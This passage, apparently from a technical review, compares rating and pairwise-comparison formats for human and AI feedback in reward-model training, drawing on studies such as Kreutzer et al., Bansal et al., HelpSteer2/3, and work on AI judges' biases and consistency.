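The two formats gave different results for about six pairs in ten. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is a milder conflict than opposite winners. But when both formats produced a winner, they produced opposite winners 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. If the formats were unrelated but produced ties and wins at the observed rates, they would still agree on 33% of the pairs that people judged. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5.

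Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their answers and found that those comparing responses had looked for different things than those rating them. In one case, the people comparing chose a dense response because the other seemed dull. The people rating marked the dense response down heavily, for its density and for not following the instructions, and gave the dull one an average score. Ratings and comparisons also contradicted each other more often when the two responses were close in quality.

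But the format probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Different people did the rating and the comparing, and even people using the same format often disagreed. In the comparisons, one annotator matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting a tie on just one side as half a match. The researchers also collected ratings of two responses shown together and checked them against ratings of the same responses shown separately. The two sets of ratings disagreed on 58% of pairs, almost as often as ratings and choices did, although both used the 1-to-7 scale. Much of the conflict therefore seems to come from ordinary noise, or from whether the annotator can see the other response, rather than from the use of numbers.

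Ratings and preferences matched far better in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the graded preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. The same annotators had given both, one right after the other, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments of each item. In the written guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators that a gap of up to one point in helpfulness meant "slightly better", a gap of one to two points "better", and anything larger "much better". A close match under those instructions doesn't show that people would give matching answers if they did each task separately.

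Despite this close match, the ratings did not capture every preference. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

### Which format trains the better reward model?

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model to predict the students' standardized ratings and another on their comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then scored 1,314 new translations with each model and checked how well the scores predicted the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the human reference. Both correlations were weak, but the model trained on ratings did clearly better, at 0.22 compared with 0.13 for the model trained on comparisons.

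Comparisons leave out the size of a difference. The usual argument for them is that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring, which makes up for the missing information. In this study, people were not more consistent with each other when they compared, so they gave less information without the expected gain in consistency.

Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that reliable feedback is easier to learn from, but one of their control experiments suggests another cause for the gap between ratings and preferences. They replaced the students with a program that scored each translation by its similarity to the reference, and derived both the ratings and the preferences from those scores. The correlations were 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for preferences. The program always gives the same translation the same score, so human inconsistency can't explain the gap in this experiment.

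Ratings may have done better partly because there were more of them, since 800 translations give 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. The test probably favored ratings too, because it checked scores across translations of many different sentences. Comparing two translations of one sentence doesn't show whether either is better than a translation of another sentence. This matters less for a chatbot's reward model, which mostly ranks responses to the same prompt.

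The study was also tiny for language model training. To keep the reward models from overfitting, the researchers added 90,000 translations that a program had scored. About four in every five training batches came from these translations, so the students' judgments were a small part of both models' training.

HelpSteer2-Preference compares ratings with preferences on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on ratings, preferences or both, using the same prompts and responses each time. The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench.

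| Training | Human judgments used | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Helpfulness ratings, 1 to 5 | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | Which response won | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength | Graded comparisons | 92.7% |
| Regression, then Bradley–Terry with strength | Both | 93.7% |
| Bradley–Terry with strength, then regression | Both | 92.2% |
| Regression, then Bradley–Terry with strength on pairs made from ratings | Ratings only | 92.9% |

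The difference between ratings and graded comparisons was small enough to be chance, which can move a score by half a point or more on a test of this size. Comparisons did clearly worse only when the loss left out how strongly annotators preferred the winner. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than using everything the annotators recorded.

The two kinds of data also worked well together, but only when the model trained on the ratings first. The researchers raised the best score in the table to 94.1% by pushing the model's parameters further in the direction the comparisons had moved them, and the model reached the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. Training on the comparisons first did worse than training on ratings alone. Bradley–Terry training lets rewards drift far from zero, and a model whose scores run down to about −30 starts with enormous errors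 when it has to predict helpfulness on the 0-to-4 scale NVIDIA used to store the five levels.

Pairs made from ratings did not improve the model. It scored 93.0% after regression and 92.9% after further training on those pairs, compared with 93.7% when annotators had made the comparisons themselves. This is to be expected, because the pairs only repeated ratings the model had already learned from. In earlier trials, Wang and colleagues had also found such pairs "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry models, but they give no figures. The result is a reason for caution about collecting ratings to sort into pairs later, as the makers of UltraFeedback and Zephyr did with GPT-4's ratings, although a difference of 0.8 points on one test is not strong evidence.

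The experiment has other weaknesses. Annotators rated the responses before comparing them, so we don't know how good their comparisons would have been without rating first. The researchers dropped pairs with no clear winner or with wide disagreement, which left only 6,766 for Bradley–Terry training, whereas regression can still learn from both ratings in a tied pair. For each method, they reported the saved version of the model that did best on RewardBench itself, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

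RewardBench has since become much less useful. Wang and colleagues, who introduced HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, some of which scored above 95%. Models could also guess some of the correct answers from formatting, because in the mathematics problems the correct solutions put the result in a box and the wrong ones put it under a heading. Wang and colleagues switched to two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but they trained all their new models on preferences, so the results don't show how models trained on ratings would have done.

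Experiments show that the content of the data can matter more than its format. A Bradley–Terry model trained on HelpSteer2's graded comparisons scored 77.3% on RM-Bench. The same starting model scored 82.4% when trained on the multilingual part of HelpSteer3, which uses the same six grades. The five-point difference came from new prompts, responses and annotators, and it is larger than any difference between formats in the HelpSteer2 experiment.

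Regression keeps the meaning of the rating scale, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. A predicted 4 means perfectly helpful and a 0 means not helpful, so a developer can discard every response below a chosen level. By contrast, the best combined model's rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response with a reward of −15 was about as likely to be preferred as rejected.

### Which format leads to a better final model?

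Kreutzer and colleagues used their reward models to improve a general translation system on TED talks. The system initially scored 27.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Training with the ratings-based reward model raised the score to 28.1, and training with the comparison-based one raised it to 27.8. Learning directly from the logged ratings, without a reward model, gave 27.5. Three repeated runs of each reward-model method differed very little, so the 0.3-point advantage for ratings is probably real, but readers might not notice it, and no one tested whether they do. When a program supplied unlimited feedback by checking every new translation against a reference, the system reached 32.5, so both kinds of human feedback produced only a small part of the possible improvement.

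This result may not apply to chatbots. Thirty students judged translations in one direction between two languages, and translators largely agree on what counts as an error, whereas people differ much more over how long or how friendly an answer should be.

Bansal and colleagues' result depended on how they measured it. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged the chosen responses against those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, some by comparing the two and others by rating each separately.

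| How the response was chosen from 64 | Win rate when people compared | Gain over random when people compared | Gain over random when people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.9% | – | – |
| By the reward model trained on ratings | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| By the reward model trained on comparisons | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons won by a wide margin when people evaluated the responses by comparing them, but training on ratings was marginally ahead when people rated them. The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. This probably has the same cause as the contradictory judgments. Comparing draws attention to some qualities and rating to others, so a reward model trained in one format picks responses that do well in that format. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much the model has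 improved.

Ratings led by 0.7 points in the second evaluation, but that result is effectively a tie. With only 553 prompts, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers spent $600 on 46,500 comparisons and $150 on 24,600 ratings, and the larger budget may account for some of the comparisons' advantage. Neither reward model was trained on human judgments.

NVIDIA's experiments show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues used DPO, which needs no separate reward model, to train Llama 3.1 either on annotators' own comparisons or on pairs made from their ratings. They tested the models on three benchmarks that use AI judges.

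| Benchmark | What the AI judge does | Before training | Annotators' comparisons | Pairs made from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | Rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 8.22 | 8.66 | 8.61 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compares it with another model's answer | 38.1 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Arena Hard | Compares it with another model's answer | 55.7 | 52.8 | 47.7 |

On all three benchmarks, training on real comparisons worked better than training on converted ratings, but the difference was negligible on the one that rates answers and large on the two that compare them. The benchmarks also differ in their questions, so this pattern could be a coincidence. Both kinds of training made the model do worse on Arena Hard.

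The choice of training algorithm had a far larger effect. With the same reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and REINFORCE produced models that scored 58.6 and 85.0 on Arena Hard, respectively. A developer with a limited budget might gain more from tuning the algorithm than from changing the annotators' form.

A better reward model doesn't always lead to a better final model. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the reward model trained on multilingual data beat the one trained on English data on RM-Bench, 82.4% to 79.9%. But when Wang and colleagues used the two reward models to train language models, the language model trained with the English one scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, and the one trained with the multilingual one scored 69.8. The two runs also used different training prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a developer can't use reward-model accuracy alone to decide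 which format of human judgment to collect.

### When AI models do the judging

Developers who use AI models as judges also have to choose between comparing and scoring. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four openly available judges from the Llama and Qwen families. For each pair of responses, they had another model rewrite the one the judge had rejected in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its facts. The rewritten response then won in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses, but in only 9% when it scored each one from 1 to 7.

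The judges also rarely called a tie when comparing responses. Tripathi and colleagues gave them pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction, and asked only about those instructions. When scoring, the judges gave both responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but when comparing, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties.

A judge that gives nearly everything the same score will rarely change its verdict, so stability alone doesn't make a judge good. To check for this, the researchers added responses that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions. Both formats usually identified the better response. When the worse response had an assertive tone, comparing became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions. Scoring was hardly affected, so the scores reflected real faults,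 at least those a program can check. Scoring might not have the same advantage for qualities such as humor, where tone is part of what the judge should assess.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to judge the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. The models also scored the responses from 1 to 10, and the average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan argues that forcing a choice produces winners even where the judge's own scores show almost no difference in quality.

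Another reading of these numbers is that the scores hid small but real differences, because they bunched near the top of the scale, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. HelpSteer2's annotators often had a consistent preference between responses they had rated equally, and an AI judge might too. The order of the responses also varied between runs, and one judge tended to favor whichever came first, so some of the changed verdicts reflect position rather than indecision. The test also used pairs of similar quality, which are the hardest to judge consistently.

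Repeating the runs helps when verdicts change at random. In this experiment, a majority vote of 11 runs matched the verdict of all 50 runs 95% of the time. Repetition wouldn't help against an assertive tone, which pushes every run in the same direction. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so current judges may be steadier.

A judge can also learn from comparisons and then give scores. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3's preferences to train reward models that first write a critique of a response and then score it. The best reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4% for the best Bradley–Terry model. Averaging 32 attempts raised its result to 85.5%. But writing a critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as returning a number, which makes these models too slow for most reinforcement learning.

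### Has anyone tested a ranking of five against pairs?

The studies covered here compare scoring with choosing between two responses. None compares full rankings of five responses with pairwise comparisons for the same amount of annotators' time, so they don't show whether InstructGPT's long rankings were a better use of that time than the pairs that replaced them.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, in which two Llama 3 models judged sets of three responses. The researchers replaced one response in each set and checked whether the other two swapped places. Under Plackett–Luce, the third response should not affect the chance that one of the other two ranks above the other. The smaller model swapped them in 10.5% of cases when the two unchanged responses came first in the prompt, and in 17.0% when the replaced response came first. The larger model did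 so in 7.1% and 13.5% of cases, respectively.

This doesn't show that ranking three is worse than comparing two. As Yagubyan found, a judge may change its verdict even when the set hasn't changed, and the experiment didn't measure how often that happened. The same Llama models were also inconsistent when comparing pairs. The smaller model chose A over B and B over C but not A over C in 10.8% of cases, and the larger one did so in 7.6%.

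Even the experiments that tested scoring against comparing didn't equalize the cost of the two methods. Kreutzer and colleagues used the same translations for both, so they collected twice as many ratings as comparisons. Bansal and colleagues spent four times as much on comparisons as on ratings. NVIDIA's annotators did both tasks in one sitting, so the cost of each is unknown.

In a fair test, separate groups of annotators would rate responses, compare pairs or rank five at a time. Each group would receive the same total pay and cover as many prompts as that money allowed. Researchers would then train reward models and language models in the same way on each set of judgments, with a loss that uses everything the annotators recorded. People would evaluate the finished models by both rating and comparing, since using only one method could favor the models trained on that kind of judgment.
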